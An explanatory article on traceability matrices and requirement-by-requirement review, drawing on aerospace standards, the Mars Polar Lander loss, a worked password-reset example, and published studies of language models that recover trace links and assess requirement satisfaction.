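# Requirement-by-requirement traceability checking by language-model reviewers

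## What a traceability matrix is and how a language-model reviewer fills one in

In requirement-by-requirement traceability checking, a reviewer takes a list of what a piece of work must do or contain, looks in the work for evidence of each requirement, and reports any for which the evidence is missing or incomplete. Engineers who write software for aircraft and spacecraft have done this for decades, and they record the results in a table called a traceability matrix. Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now read the work and fill in the table.

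In holistic review, a human or machine reviewer reads the whole work and gives one overall judgment or an open list of problems. This tends to miss omissions, because a missing passage gives the reviewer nothing to notice. In itemized review, the reviewer gives a separate verdict on each listed requirement, so a missing feature still has a row in the table.

A requirement here is a statement of one thing the work must do or contain, phrased so that someone can check it on its own. The artifact is the work under review, which may be code, a design, a document or a clinical note. A trace link records a relation between a requirement and a part of an artifact, for instance between the sentence "the alarm sounds above 80 degrees" and the function that sounds the alarm. The traceability matrix collects these links, often in a table with a row for each requirement and columns for its design element,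 code and test.

NASA's *SWE-052*, the page on tracing in the agency's software engineering handbook, advises giving each requirement its own number and listing it only once, preferably with its full text beside the number. One requirement may lead to several parts of the design, and one test may cover several requirements. An empty cell in the test column signals a problem, because no test procedure covers that requirement. NASA also recommends assigning one team member to maintain the matrix, since the upkeep takes a lot of work.

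### Tracing forward and backward

Forward tracing follows each requirement's links into the design, the code and the tests to check whether the requirement has been implemented and tested. If the links stop before the code, functionality is missing, and if they stop at the code, the requirement hasn't been tested.

Backward tracing means starting from a piece of the work and looking for the requirement that justifies it. NASA calls an element with no such requirement an "orphan". The project team then has to discuss whether it needs the orphan and, if so, write the missing requirement. If the team doesn't need it, the product has a feature that nobody asked for, which adds complexity and another way for things to go wrong.

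The chain can also run further back than the specification. *Natural Language Processing for Requirements Traceability* (Guo, Steghöfer and colleagues, 2024) gives a traceability research centre's definition, which links a requirement back to stakeholders' reasons for it, the hazards it guards against and the regulations behind it. In 1994, Orlena Gotel and Anthony Finkelstein wrote what became the usual definition, which involves following a requirement in both directions. Aviation rules required something similar before then.

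### What the aviation and automotive standards require

Those aviation rules are a document called DO-178, now in its third revision. Holloway notes in *Making the Implicit Explicit* that compliance with the 1992 edition, DO-178B, was for about two decades the main route to regulatory approval for software on commercial airplanes. Its successor, DO-178C, came out in December 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes it in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) as one acceptable way of showing compliance among possible others. It is therefore not strictly law, but a company that chooses it must follow it in all applicable respects.

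DO-178C obliges the developer to keep "trace data" that show links in both directions between six pairs of records:

- system requirements and high-level software requirements
- high-level and low-level software requirements
- low-level requirements and source code
- software requirements and test cases
- test cases and test procedures
- test procedures and test results

An inspector can therefore start from a sentence about the aircraft and reach the result of a particular test, or start from a line of code and reach the sentence about the aircraft. Most of this predated the 2011 edition. According to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's own engineers, the older edition already included tracing in both directions, though its wording obscured this, and inspectors had always evaluated it that way. The new edition made the trace data a separate record that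 the developer has to produce, and it specified that test cases, procedures and results must all lead back to requirements.

DO-178C has its own terms for what backward tracing finds. "Extraneous code" is any code that traces to no system or software requirement, including dead code, which is there because of a design error. An orphan can also be legitimate, because designers sometimes need a software requirement that goes beyond anything in the level above. DO-178C calls this a "derived requirement". The developer must write down why the requirement exists and pass it to the people who assess the safety of the whole system, who might otherwise never hear of it.

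ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, similarly requires developers to verify critical requirements and to demonstrate through tracing that they did so. For software in its classes A, B and C, NASA requires links from the software requirements to the higher-level requirements, the hazards, the design, the tests and the recorded faults, and from the design to the code. For class D, it requires only the links from the software requirements to the hazards, tests and recorded faults.

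### A requirement lost between two levels

NASA lost contact with Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999, as the spacecraft began its descent. A special review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) investigated the loss. Its March 2000 report, *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, contains an unusually clear example of a requirement that was lost between one document and the next.

Each of the lander's three legs carried a magnetic sensor that signalled contact with the ground. The software read the sensors every 10 milliseconds and treated two positive readings in a row from any one leg as a touchdown, which was its cue to cut the engines. But the legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, and the jolt could make a sensor give a brief false signal. The software stored the false touchdown and never cleared it. Once the radar sensed an altitude of 40 metres and the software enabled engine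 shutdown, the stored touchdown would have cut the engines at once, and the lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second. Engineers later deployed the three legs of a sister lander twice in a chamber at Martian temperatures. They measured false signals of between 7.3 and 26.5 milliseconds and concluded that both deployments would have led to an early shutdown.

The system-level document had a safeguard against this. Its first requirement on the sensors combined three statements: the software should sample the sensors 100 times a second; it should start sampling before the lander entered the atmosphere, to keep the processor load constant; and it should not *use* the data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface (later changed to 40). The software specification derived from these requirements left out only the last statement, so no unit test covered it. That statement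 was also missing from the list of requirements for system testing.

Splitting requirements finely before tracing them makes gaps easier to see. A matrix with a single row for "requirement 1" might well have looked complete, because the sampling rate appeared in the software specification and could fill the cell. With one row per statement, the last row would have been empty in both the specification and test columns.

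A better matrix might not have saved the lander. The lost statement did not mention false signals from the legs, and the software designers did not know about them, although a leg test on 16 June 1997 had shown them two weeks before the code review meeting. The code did wait until 40 metres before acting on a touchdown signal, but it could act on one stored from earlier. A reviewer who asked whether the software ignores the sensors above 40 metres would have found that safeguard and could easily have stopped looking. JPL's board thought that a test of the lost statement could have exposed the problem. A test engineer on the 2001 lander eventually found it by accident, after pressing the touchdown button too early, releasing it, and seeing the engines shut down anyway.

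The cause is also uncertain. According to *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, printed by SpaceNews, there is compelling evidence for the premature shutdown, but no flight data corroborate it, so other failures remain possible.

### The reviewer's procedure

Guo and colleagues report that developers mostly avoid tracing unless a regulator requires it, because they think making links and keeping them current as the software changes takes too much effort. Even in regulated fields, developers often add the links late, only for certification, and the links turn out to be incomplete, wrong or contradictory. Researchers have tried for years to automate at least the task of finding links after the fact, which is known as trace link recovery.

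A reviewer also needs to know whether the design meets the requirement it is linked to. Guo and colleagues reprint an exchange in which other researchers gave the language model Claude a requirement and a passage of design text and asked whether a trace link connected them. The requirement was that a component decode errors and put them on an error queue. According to the design passage, errors during start-up go into a global variable because the queue does not exist yet, and later errors go to the queue. Claude answered that there was a link, which is right because both passages concern the same queue. To decide whether the design meets the requirement, a reviewer would still have to find out what happens to the start-up errors and whether the requirement covers them.

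An itemized review by a language model has to settle both things. The procedure runs as follows.

1. Split the specification into separately checkable requirements and number them. A sentence with an "and" in it often holds two. Whatever drops out at this step stays out, because no later step goes back to the original text.
2. Take one requirement and search the artifact for evidence of it. The model may have the whole artifact in its prompt, or it may have tools for searching files and opening them. It should look for the behaviour as well as the words, since code that ends a session may never use the word "logout".
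3. Cite the location of the evidence, by file and line or by section and sentence, so that a person can check it in a few seconds. Where the search turned up nothing, the citation becomes a note of what the reviewer searched and for what.
4. Give a verdict.
5. When every row has a verdict, report the gaps, and then go through the artifact in the other direction for parts that no row accounts for.

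Four verdicts are enough for most purposes. *Met* means the cited evidence covers the whole requirement. *Partly met* means only part of what the requirement calls for is there. *Unaddressed* means the reviewer searched the places where an implementation could be and found none. *Undetermined* means the available material does not settle the question, for example because the answer depends on a file the reviewer cannot open or on behaviour that only shows when the program runs. Without this last option, the reviewer has to guess, and readers cannot tell the guess from a finding.

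### A password-reset feature, requirement by requirement

Suppose that a product manager writes this specification for a website:

> A user who has forgotten their password can request a reset link, which we send to their registered email address. The link expires after 30 minutes and works only once. The message on the screen must be the same whether or not the address belongs to an account. A successful reset signs the user out everywhere.

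The four sentences contain five requirements, since the second sentence holds two. A programmer (or a coding agent) delivers the following code.

```
 1  def request_reset(email):
 2      user = users.find(email)
 3      if user is None:
 4          return message("reset.unknown")
 5      token = random_token()
 6      expires = now() + minutes(30)
 7      resets.save(token, user.id, expires)
 8      link = SITE + "/reset/" + token
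 9      log.info("reset link: " + link)
10      mail.send(user.email, link)
11      return message("reset.sent")
12
13  def complete_reset(token, new_password):
14      entry = resets.find(token)
15      if entry is None:
16          return message("reset.invalid")
17      users.set_password(entry.user_id, new_password)
18      resets.delete(token)
19      return message("reset.done")
```

It comes with three tests, all of which pass. T1 requests a reset and checks that an email with a link is sent. T2 uses the same link twice and checks that the second attempt is refused. T3 checks that the saved record has an expiry time 30 minutes ahead. The reviewer can open the rest of the website's code but not the text of the on-screen messages, which is stored separately.

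On a quick read the code looks fine. It is short, the names are sensible, there is an expiry time and even a test for the expiry time. The finished matrix looks like this:

| No. | Requirement | Evidence | Test | Verdict | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | On request, the site emails a reset link to the registered address | Lines 5, 8 and 10 | T1 | Met | None |
| R2 | The link stops working 30 minutes after issue | Lines 6–7 store an expiry time | T3, for the storing only | Partly met | Nothing in lines 13–19 compares the expiry time with the clock, so an old link still works |
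| R3 | The link works only once | Line 18 deletes the token; lines 14–16 refuse an unknown one | T2 | Met | None |
| R4 | The message after a request is the same for known and unknown addresses | Lines 4 and 11 fetch two different message entries | None | Undetermined | The wording of both entries is out of reach |
| R5 | A successful reset ends all the user's existing sessions | None. Searched for code that ends sessions; `set_password` only writes the new password | None | Unaddressed | The feature is missing |

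For R2, a traceability link alone would have led to the wrong verdict. The requirement is correctly linked to lines 6 and 7 and has a passing test, yet a reset link that a user requested last March would still open the account today. The reviewer discovers this only by asking what the requirement needs. The code has to store a time and check it later, but it only stores it. The verdict is "partly met" because it records how much of the implementation exists, which lets the programmer see that the repair is small, a comparison in `complete_reset`. That verdict could seem too lenient, since for the user the link never expires, so the reviewer should note the seriousness of the gap separately.

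R5 shows the advantage of working from a list of requirements. The missing behavior doesn't make any line of the code wrong, and someone reading only the code would have no particular reason to think about sessions. Since there is no line to cite, the entry describes the search so that the reader can judge whether it was wide enough. The reviewer was right to open `set_password`, because a function with that name could reasonably have ended the sessions itself.

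The backward pass then finds a problem that has no row in the matrix. Line 9 writes the complete reset link into the server's log, which none of the five requirements justifies. In NASA's terms, the line is an orphan. Anyone who can read the log can take over an account while the link is unused, which may be a long time because of R2, so this is arguably the most dangerous line in the code. It was probably a debugging aid that the programmer forgot to remove.

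Tracing in both directions still misses one weakness, which is that the specification sets no limit on how many reset emails a stranger can trigger for the same address. A security specialist would want a limit, but the procedure as described does not flag its absence, because no row requires one and no line of code refers to one.

### Precision, recall and false alarms

To measure how good such a reviewer is, an experimenter needs the true answers and a way of counting. Suppose someone fetches the message texts and finds that both entries have the same wording. Then R4 was met, and two of the feature's five requirements, R2 and R5, have true faults. We leave the log line out of the count for now.

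Precision is the share of reported faults that are real:

precision = real faults reported ÷ all faults reported

Recall is the share of real faults that the reviewer reported:

recall = real faults reported ÷ all real faults

A false alarm, which is a reported fault where there is none, lowers precision but doesn't change recall. A missed fault lowers recall. Suppose three reviewers check the same code. Reviewer A produced the matrix above and reported R2 and R5 as faults. Reviewer B overlooked line 18 and reported R3 as well as R2 and R5. Reviewer C read the code as a whole, noticed that the code never checks the expiry time, and reported only that.

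| Reviewer | Reported faults | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | R2, R5 | 0 | 2 of 2, or 100% | 2 of 2, or 100% |
| B | R2, R3, R5 | 1 | 2 of 3, or 67% | 2 of 2, or 100% |
| C | R2 | 0 | 1 of 1, or 100% | 1 of 2, or 50% |

Reviewer C makes no false claims but misses half of the faults, while Reviewer B finds them all but wastes some of the programmer's time on line 18. Which is better depends on how much harm a missed fault would do compared with the time lost to an unnecessary check, and that is very different for a spacecraft and for a school website.

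Reviewer A's perfect score depends on counting "undetermined" for R4 as no report. Counting it as a reported fault would give A one false alarm and a precision of 67%, the same as B. If the two messages had turned out to differ, R4 would have been a third real fault, and A's recall would have fallen to 67% under the original count. Published figures for different systems are hard to compare without knowing how the experimenters handled such cases.

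False alarms also matter more as the list grows, because decent work meets most of its requirements. Suppose a specification has 200 requirements and the work fails 10 of them. A reviewer that catches 9 of the 10 faults has a recall of 90%. But if it also wrongly flags one in ten of the 190 sound requirements, it raises 19 false alarms, so only 9 of its 28 findings are real, a precision of about 32%. After a few such reports, many programmers would stop reading them carefully.

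Precision and recall measure something different when experimenters apply them to trace links instead of faults. The password example has four true links between requirements and functions: R1, R2 and R4 link to `request_reset`, and R3 links to `complete_reset`. R5 has no link because no function implements it. A program that lists exactly those four trace links scores 100% on both measures, even though old reset links still work and the user's other sessions stay open.

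## Tracing requirements to code in three test projects

The password-reset code was 19 lines long, so a reviewer could read all of it for every requirement. A real project may have hundreds of files, so the reviewer first has to work out which ones to open. If it never opens the right file, its verdict will probably be wrong, however carefully it reads the others. Researchers mostly study trace link recovery on a few old projects for which people have already written down the correct links. They run a program on the requirements and code, then compare the links it finds with the correct ones.

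Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues tested several language-model methods on three of these projects, all written in Java (*Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches*, 2026).

| Project | Field | Requirements | Code files | Possible pairs | True links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eTour | Tourism | 58 use cases | 116 | 6,728 | 308 |
| iTrust | Healthcare | 131 use cases | 226 | 29,606 | 286 |
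| Dronology | Drone control | 57 "shall" sentences | 184 | 10,488 | 393 |

A use case describes what a user does with the system and how the system responds. A true link is a correct match between one requirement and one file. In iTrust, fewer than 1% of the possible requirement-file pairs are true links, so a program has to be very selective for even half of the links it reports to be correct.

### From matching words to asking a language model

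Programs for this task date back to the 1990s, and the early ones compared words. A vector space model turns a requirement and a code file into weighted word counts and scores the pair by how much the counts overlap. Latent semantic indexing also accounts for which words tend to occur together, so two texts can match without sharing exact terms. Both techniques perform poorly when the requirement and the code use different vocabulary. In eTour, for instance, a tourist "inserts a feedback", and one of the methods that handle this is named `insertVisitBC`.

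In *How Requirements Quality Makes (or Breaks) Traceability Link Recovery*, Hey and Frattini (2026) ran both methods on eTour and iTrust. They tuned the cut-off scores on the answer key, which inflates the results. Even so, latent semantic indexing found only 45% of the true links in eTour and about a quarter of those in iTrust, and more than half of the links it reported in each project were wrong.

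Researchers later trained neural networks, and then language models such as BERT, on pairs that people had labelled as linked or not linked. According to *ReqToCode* (2026), the networks could detect relations that similar wording alone doesn't reveal. But *Synergistic Enhancement of Requirement-to-Code Traceability* (2025) points out that such models need a lot of good labelled data, and a team trying to recover its missing links may well have none.

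Large language models can trace requirements to code without training examples from the project. Fuchß, Hey and colleagues combined a large language model with a search step in *LiSSA*.

1. An embedding model converts each requirement and each code file into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings should get similar vectors.
2. For each requirement, the program keeps the 20 files whose vectors are closest to the requirement's.
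3. A language model receives the requirement together with one of these files and answers yes or no to the question of whether a trace link connects them. The program repeats this for each of the 20.

Using OpenAI's GPT-4o, LiSSA found 73% of the true links in eTour with 41% precision, and 45% of those in iTrust with 20% precision. Splitting the requirements into sentences and the code into smaller pieces worsened the results on average. LiSSA beat the older methods on average, but Fuchß and colleagues judged it not good enough for practical use, even with a person checking its output.

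A team could avoid the search altogether by recording the links while it writes the code.

### The retrieval ceiling

If the search step, or retriever, leaves a file out of the 20 files it selects, the language model never receives it, so the retriever's recall is an upper limit on the recall of the whole program.

eTour's use case UC53 shows how this happens. A tourist submits feedback on a site. The system checks that the tourist has not already done so, validates the form, stores the feedback and adds the site to the tourist's list of visited sites. The answer key links this use case to six files. According to Banerjee and colleagues, existing retrieval-based methods find two of them, `IDBVisitBC` and `DBVisitPR`, whose vocabulary is close to that of the use case. They miss these four:

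- `IDBVisitPR`, which declares another of the operations for storing feedback
- `CulturalHeritageVisitChecker`, which validates the data
- `ControlData`, which also validates visits, but only in 30 of its 281 lines
- `SiteTableModel`, which does not contain the words "feedback", "visit", "rating" or "comment" at all

The low similarity of the texts is the likely reason, though the language model can also reject a correct file that the retriever found when it answers the yes-or-no question. To separate these two causes, the researchers ran the retriever alone and counted how many true links were among the 20 files it returned for each requirement. It found 248 of 308 in eTour (80.5%), 152 of 286 in iTrust (53.1%) and 176 of 393 in Dronology (44.8%). With this retriever, even a perfect language model would miss more than half of the Dronology links.

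Part of the Dronology ceiling comes from the limit on how many files the retriever returns. The answer key links requirement RE77, that each waypoint must have a longitude, latitude and altitude, to 76 files. A retriever that returns 20 files must miss at least 56 of them, about a quarter of all the links it missed in the project. Some of the 76 links also look doubtful. For example, one is to `DummyLockObject`, which has no obvious connection to coordinates.

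Retrieval wasn't always the main cause of missed links. When the researchers ran LiSSA's original prompt with the newer GPT-5, the program found 169 true links in eTour. The retriever missed 60, and the language model rejected another 79. In iTrust, the retriever missed 134 and the model rejected 15. In Dronology, the figures were 217 and 81. GPT-5 was more cautious than GPT-4o, with higher precision in all three projects but lower recall in eTour and Dronology. It also had to judge each file in isolation, which is difficult when a file implements only a small part of a requirement.

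### Tracer, Corrector and Debater

Models released since 2025 can take in much more text at once, so projects of this size no longer need the retriever. Banerjee and colleagues built three methods that give GPT-5 one requirement at a time with all the code. They used the August 2025 version, which was over a year old when the study came out.

Tracer, the simplest approach, puts the requirement and every code file in one prompt, and the model returns a list of linked files with its reasons. The researchers tried two versions of the prompt. The cautious version adapts LiSSA's question to a list of files. The recall version adds an instruction to maximize recall and "prefer false positives over false negatives".

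Corrector adds a check of Tracer's answer.

1. Tracer, with the recall prompt, proposes a list of files.
2. A second call to the model plays a critic. It receives the proposed files and names those that it considers wrong, with reasons. It may not add any.
3. A third call plays an author, who receives the proposed files and the critic's objections and decides on the final list.

The critic can be overcautious, and the author can overrule it. But if Tracer missed a file in step 1, Corrector cannot recover it.

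Debater has the model argue both sides.

1. One debater receives the requirement and all the code and lists the files that should have a link. A second debater receives the same material and lists the files that should not. Both give reasons.
2. They exchange lists. The debater in favour of links looks through the rejected files for any that deserve one, and the opponent looks through the proposed files for any that don't.
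3. A judge receives both lists and all the arguments and decides on the final links.

Step 2 can therefore still recover a file that the first debater overlooked. The judge's prompt contains the arguments but not the code, so a debater who misdescribes a file could mislead the judge. The researchers allowed only one round of debate because they wanted to measure the effect of debating at all, not of repeating it.

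### Precision, recall and F2

Every method here can raise its recall by listing more files, at the cost of more false links. To compare them with a single number, traceability researchers often use the F2 score:

F2 = (5 × precision × recall) ÷ (4 × precision + recall)

F2 gives more weight to recall than to precision. The reason, according to Banerjee and colleagues, is that a person can reject a false link fairly quickly, while finding a missed one may mean going through all the possible pairs again. The weighting is easier to see when we write the same formula with counts:

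F2 = (5 × true links found) ÷ (5 × true links found + 4 × true links missed + false links)

One missed link adds as much to the denominator of F2 as four false ones. In eTour, Tracer with the recall prompt found 269 true links, missed 39 and reported 872 false ones. Its precision was 269 ÷ 1,141, or 23.6%, and its recall was 269 ÷ 308, or 87.3%. Its F2 was (5 × 269) ÷ (5 × 269 + 4 × 39 + 872) = 1,345 ÷ 2,373, or 56.7%, although more than three quarters of the links it reported were wrong.

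The following figures are averages over the three projects, with each project counting equally. LiSSA also runs on GPT-5 here.

| Method | Prompt | Precision | Recall | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSSA | Cautious | 43.6% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| LiSSA | Recall | 30.2% | 55.1% | 46.6% |
| Tracer | Cautious | 43.5% | 50.4% | 46.8% |
| Tracer | Recall | 17.8% | 80.9% | 46.3% |
| Corrector | Recall | 26.9% | 66.5% | 49.4% |
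| Debater | Cautious | 35.8% | 60.2% | 50.8% |
| Debater | Recall | 24.5% | 71.0% | 49.5% |

With the cautious prompt, giving the model all the code clearly improved the results. Tracer found more true links than LiSSA at practically the same precision. With the recall prompt, the two had almost the same F2, but Tracer found far more of the true links and reported far more false ones. Which is better with that prompt depends on how much checking someone is willing to do.

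The instruction added to the prompt changed Tracer's results more than the critic or the debate did. It raised average recall by 30 percentage points and cut precision by more than half. Reports of such a system's recall should therefore include the prompt.

Checking the answers removed many false links and some true ones. Compared with Tracer on the recall prompt, Debater reported 1,591 fewer false links across the three projects and 106 fewer true ones, 76 of them in Dronology. Corrector reported 1,956 fewer false links and 148 fewer true ones.

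The small differences in average F2 deserve little weight because there are only three projects, and a single method's score varies far more between projects than the average scores vary between methods. For example, Debater with the cautious prompt scored 64% in eTour and 36% in Dronology. The projects have also been public for years, so they may have been in the models' training data. Fuchß and colleagues say they could not rule this out for their own results.

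Someone also has to check the listed links. Tracer with the recall prompt listed 2,119 links for iTrust, about 16 files per use case, when the true average is about 2. Checking these is still much less work than checking all 29,606 pairs. Debater cut the list to 1,513. In eTour, Tracer listed 1,141 links, about as many as the plain retriever (20 files for each of 58 use cases, or 1,160). Tracer's list contained 269 true links and the retriever's 248, a modest gain for putting a whole codebase into every prompt. The gain was much larger in iTrust, where Tracer found 245 true links and the retriever found 152, even though Tracer's list was shorter.

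Some published scores for these projects are much higher. *R2Code* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1, a similar score that weighs precision and recall equally, of about 73% for both iTrust and eTour. Its program breaks each requirement into intent, actions, conditions and outputs, compares these with matching features of the code, and has the model check its own explanation of each link. But the paper's version of iTrust has 335 requirements and 1,156 true links, against 131 and 286 above, so the scores are not comparable. The paper's figures also conflict. It gives a recall of 70.5% for iTrust, which would be about 815 true links, but elsewhere counts 1,156 correct links, which would be all of them.

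### What a wrong link does to the matrix

In the password example, the empty evidence cell for R5 showed that a successful reset did not sign the user out everywhere. A program instructed to prefer false positives could easily have linked R5 to `complete_reset`, since that function performs the reset. The cell would then refer to real code, and a manager looking for empty cells would skip the row.

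If the program misses every link between a requirement and its code files, the requirement looks unaddressed even though the feature exists. If it misses only some of the links, the feature may look half finished.

iTrust's use case UC26S2 shows how this could happen. A health professional can view a lab procedure with the patient's name, the procedure code, its status, a timestamp and the lab technician's name. The answer key links the use case to six files. Tracer with the cautious prompt found only one of them, `LabProcedureDAO`, whose comments repeat the wording of the use case, and added four false links. The lab procedure stores the patient and the technician only as numbers, and other files look up their names. A reviewer who relied on Tracer's one correct file could reasonably but wrongly report that two of the five items were missing.

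Debater did better here. With the cautious prompt, it also found `AuthDAO`, which helps turn a number into a name. This file is easy to reject at first sight because its comments describe it as an authentication file and don't mention lab procedures. Debater also found a third file, `LabProcUAPAction`, whose comments refer to a different group of staff from the one in the use case. With the recall prompt, it found a fourth correct file, and the list grew from 8 files to 16, 12 of them wrong. None of these runs found `GetUserNameAction`, although its name describes exactly what the use case needs.

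The researchers compared the methods in this way on 55 of the iTrust use cases. In 12 of them, Debater with the cautious prompt found links that Tracer had missed. Switching Debater to the recall prompt added more true links in 8.

The harm a false link does depends on how the links are used. If a reviewer then reads each linked file to check whether it meets the requirement, a false link mostly wastes time, and it makes sense to favour recall, as F2 does. If nobody checks, and the team counts every requirement with a link as implemented, false links are the more dangerous error. F2 is then the wrong measure, because it favours programs that list many doubtful files and so leave hardly any cells empty.

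### Requirements that nothing implements

These benchmarks give a program no credit for answering that no file implements a requirement, even though that is the most important answer for finding omissions.

Precision, recall and F2 are calculated from the total numbers of correct, false and missed links. When a requirement has no true links and the program correctly returns an empty list, these totals don't change, so the scores stay the same. If the program lists five files instead, the five false links are counted together with hundreds of others. The published figures don't show how many false links came from requirements with no true links.

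Few requirements in the three projects lack links to code. Banerjee and colleagues found true links for 57 of the 58 use cases in eTour, 105 of the 131 in iTrust and all 57 requirements in Dronology. The remaining 27 use cases may not be real omissions, because the people who made the answer key may have overlooked a link, or the use case may not describe anything that needs its own code. Hey and Frattini labelled use cases without links "meaningless" and left this label out of their analysis because its distribution was too uneven.

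A recall of 81% therefore measures the share of existing links that Tracer finds, not how often it would notice a missing feature. To measure that, an experimenter could delete the code for some of the requirements and count how many of them Tracer returns an empty list for. Tracer would probably return few empty lists with the recall prompt, which produced 16 files per use case in iTrust.

### How the wording of requirements affects the search

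The retriever did best in eTour, likely because of the wording of the use cases, which follow a template and often mention implementation details. In 37 of the 57 use cases with links, Banerjee and colleagues found words that also appear in names inside the linked files.

The iTrust use cases are closer to fragments. UC6S1 requires a list of health professionals with their name, specialty, address and date of last visit, and whether each one is a designated professional "for this patient". The meaning of the designation and the part of the system that provides the data are explained only in two neighbouring use cases, UC6S2 on designating professionals and UC6S3 on searching for them, but the program handles each use case separately. Tracer with the cautious prompt found one of the three correct files for UC6S1 and missed the two whose vocabulary appears in the neighbouring use cases. The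 researchers counted 97 of the 105 linked iTrust use cases as belonging to a feature spread over several use cases.

Hey and Frattini tested such effects statistically in June 2026. They labelled the 189 use cases of eTour and iTrust for 28 features that textbooks treat as defects or signs of poor quality, and ran five recovery methods, from word matching to LiSSA. Twelve features were too rare or too uneven to analyse. Thirteen of the other 16 had at least a weak effect on precision, recall or one of the combined scores. An effect counted as at least weak if the middle half of its plausible values lay on one side of zero, which is a low threshold.

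Scattered requirements lowered every score. Long steps, negations, and pronouns that refer back to earlier text also lowered scores, as did sentences that don't start with a noun phrase, such as "Activate the feature", which leaves out who activates it. Use cases were somewhat easier to trace when they mentioned the inner workings of the system or mixed alternative paths into the main sequence of steps. Textbooks rightly advise against both, because a requirement that prescribes the implementation can force design decisions too early. But removing such details may make the links between requirements and code harder to recover.

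One of the positive effects is probably an artefact. Precision was about 20 percentage points higher for use cases with 12 true links than for those with the fewest. Hey and Frattini treated many links as a sign that a use case mixes several functions, but a method that always returns 20 files will have higher precision when more files are correct, whatever the quality of the writing. The effect appeared mainly in the retriever on its own, while LiSSA stayed fairly stable.

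These results complicate the advice to split a specification into separately checkable requirements, because splitting can remove context needed to search the code. If "A successful reset signs the user out everywhere" becomes "The user is signed out everywhere", the requirement no longer indicates when this should happen or where to look. Each row should therefore repeat its subject and the feature name, even if this makes the matrix tedious to read.

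The condition of the code also matters, especially for tracing methods that read all of it. In iTrust, 216 of the 226 classes have comments explaining what they do, and the file names show each file's role. Tracer's advantage over LiSSA with the cautious prompt was largest on iTrust. eTour's programmers wrote their comments in Italian, and the English translation is partly wrong. According to one comment, a method returns nothing when it finds a match, but it actually returns nothing when there is no match. This hardly affects a retriever, because the relevant words are still there, but a language model that relies on the comment may misjudge the file.

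### Checking recorded links in an automotive project

Companies in regulated industries often already have traceability links and need to know which ones are wrong. For *TVR*, Niu, Pan and colleagues (2025) worked with an automotive company that spends several weeks a year checking its links by hand. The requirements concern diagnostic trouble codes, the fault codes that a mechanic reads from a car's computer. A stakeholder requirement might be that the car sets a code when an expected message stops arriving, and the linked system requirement gives the exact condition on named messages. These links connect two levels of requirements, like those between the two Mars Polar Lander documents, rather than requirements and code.

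The researchers collected 1,320 stakeholder requirements, 48 system requirements and the 2,132 links that engineers had recorded between these requirements. Two of the researchers checked every link by hand, following guidelines from the company's engineers, and found that 219 links, about one in ten, were invalid.

For each link, the program TVR searches the links that people have already labelled and adds the three most similar valid ones and the three most similar invalid ones to the prompt as examples. The language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024, then answers yes or no to whether the system requirement covers the message or signal that the stakeholder requirement mentions.

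TVR classified 98.87% of the links correctly, compared with 79.55% for the same model without the examples. About nine in ten links were valid, so a program that marked every link valid would have scored about 90%. The share of invalid links caught is therefore a better measure, and TVR caught 93% of them.

The share of invalid links that TVR caught fell to 75% when the wording was unfamiliar, though overall accuracy was still 97.13%. The company's stakeholder requirements come in four phrasings, and in this test the researchers let TVR take examples only from the three that the requirement did not use. If the company started to phrase its requirements in a new way, about a quarter of the invalid links could get through until someone labelled new examples, with little effect on overall accuracy.

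Niu and colleagues also used TVR to look for links that the engineers had forgotten. They started with more than 61,000 unlinked pairs of requirements and used simple rules to exclude pairs that concerned different types of fault, that combined setting a code with clearing one, or that had no message in common. TVR proposed links for 502 of the remaining 1,919 pairs, and the researchers confirmed 429 (85.5%). All 73 errors occurred because the condition that the car be running also counts as a message, and TVR treated it as the relevant one.

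This is far more precise than any of the results for code, but the task is easier. The requirements follow a few fixed patterns, and both sides of a true link contain the same message name. The recall of this search is unknown because the researchers did not report checking the 1,417 pairs that TVR rejected or the tens of thousands that the rules had excluded. Before the experiment, they had also removed every system requirement without a recorded link. They write that in practice someone should flag and correct such requirements first.

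## Judging whether a requirement is met: two experiments

A reviewer that has found every relevant part of a design or codebase still has to decide whether those parts meet the requirement. Poudel, Lin and Cleland-Huang (2023), in *Leveraging Transformer-based Language Models to Automate Requirements Satisfaction Assessment*, give an example from an isolette (an incubator for newborns). One requirement is that the thermostat run a self-test at startup when someone presses the self-test button. It is linked to three design statements: the system starts in an initialization mode, the regulator tests itself during initialization, and the system enters a failed mode if initialization takes too long. All three links are correct, but none of the statements mentions a button, so the design doesn't fully meet the requirement.

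### Satisfaction assessment with small language models

Researchers call this task requirements satisfaction assessment. Poudel and her colleagues ask whether the design elements linked to a requirement together cover it. To automate the task, they count a requirement as satisfied when all its main concepts appear somewhere in the linked elements. Earlier programs split the requirement and the design elements into short phrases and compared them one by one, which loses any meaning that depends on the whole sentence.

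The study defines two kinds of fault:

- A *replaced design element* is one that should be in the linked set but has an unrelated element in its place.
- A *missing design element* is one that should be in the set but isn't there, with nothing in its place.

The five datasets came from four projects: a NASA scientific instrument, an electronic health record system, the drone project Dronology and a subway signalling system, which supplied two of the datasets. The researchers took the engineers' recorded links as correct and made faulty versions in two ways. They swapped in random elements to create up to 500 faulty sets per requirement, and they removed elements in every combination that left at least one.

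They then trained three small language models, BERT, sciBERT (pretrained on scientific papers) and seBERT (pretrained on text from software projects), on these sets. Each model took a requirement and all its linked design elements as input and classified the set as satisfying the requirement or not. On average, sciBERT reached an F2 of 40.5% for replaced elements and 90.2% for missing ones, compared with 7.7% and 48.7% for a program that matched phrases.

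The 90.2% is somewhat suspect because it covers only requirements with four design elements, and the test sets held just 6 to 12 requirements per project, including those with fewer elements. Among the four-element requirements, a complete set always had four elements and an incomplete one had at most three, so a model could have done well partly by counting.

The answer key also assumes that every set of links the engineers recorded satisfies its requirement. By that standard, the isolette design would pass even without its button. The experiment measured whether a model notices when someone has tampered with a set of links. A design that never covered the requirement may be harder to spot.

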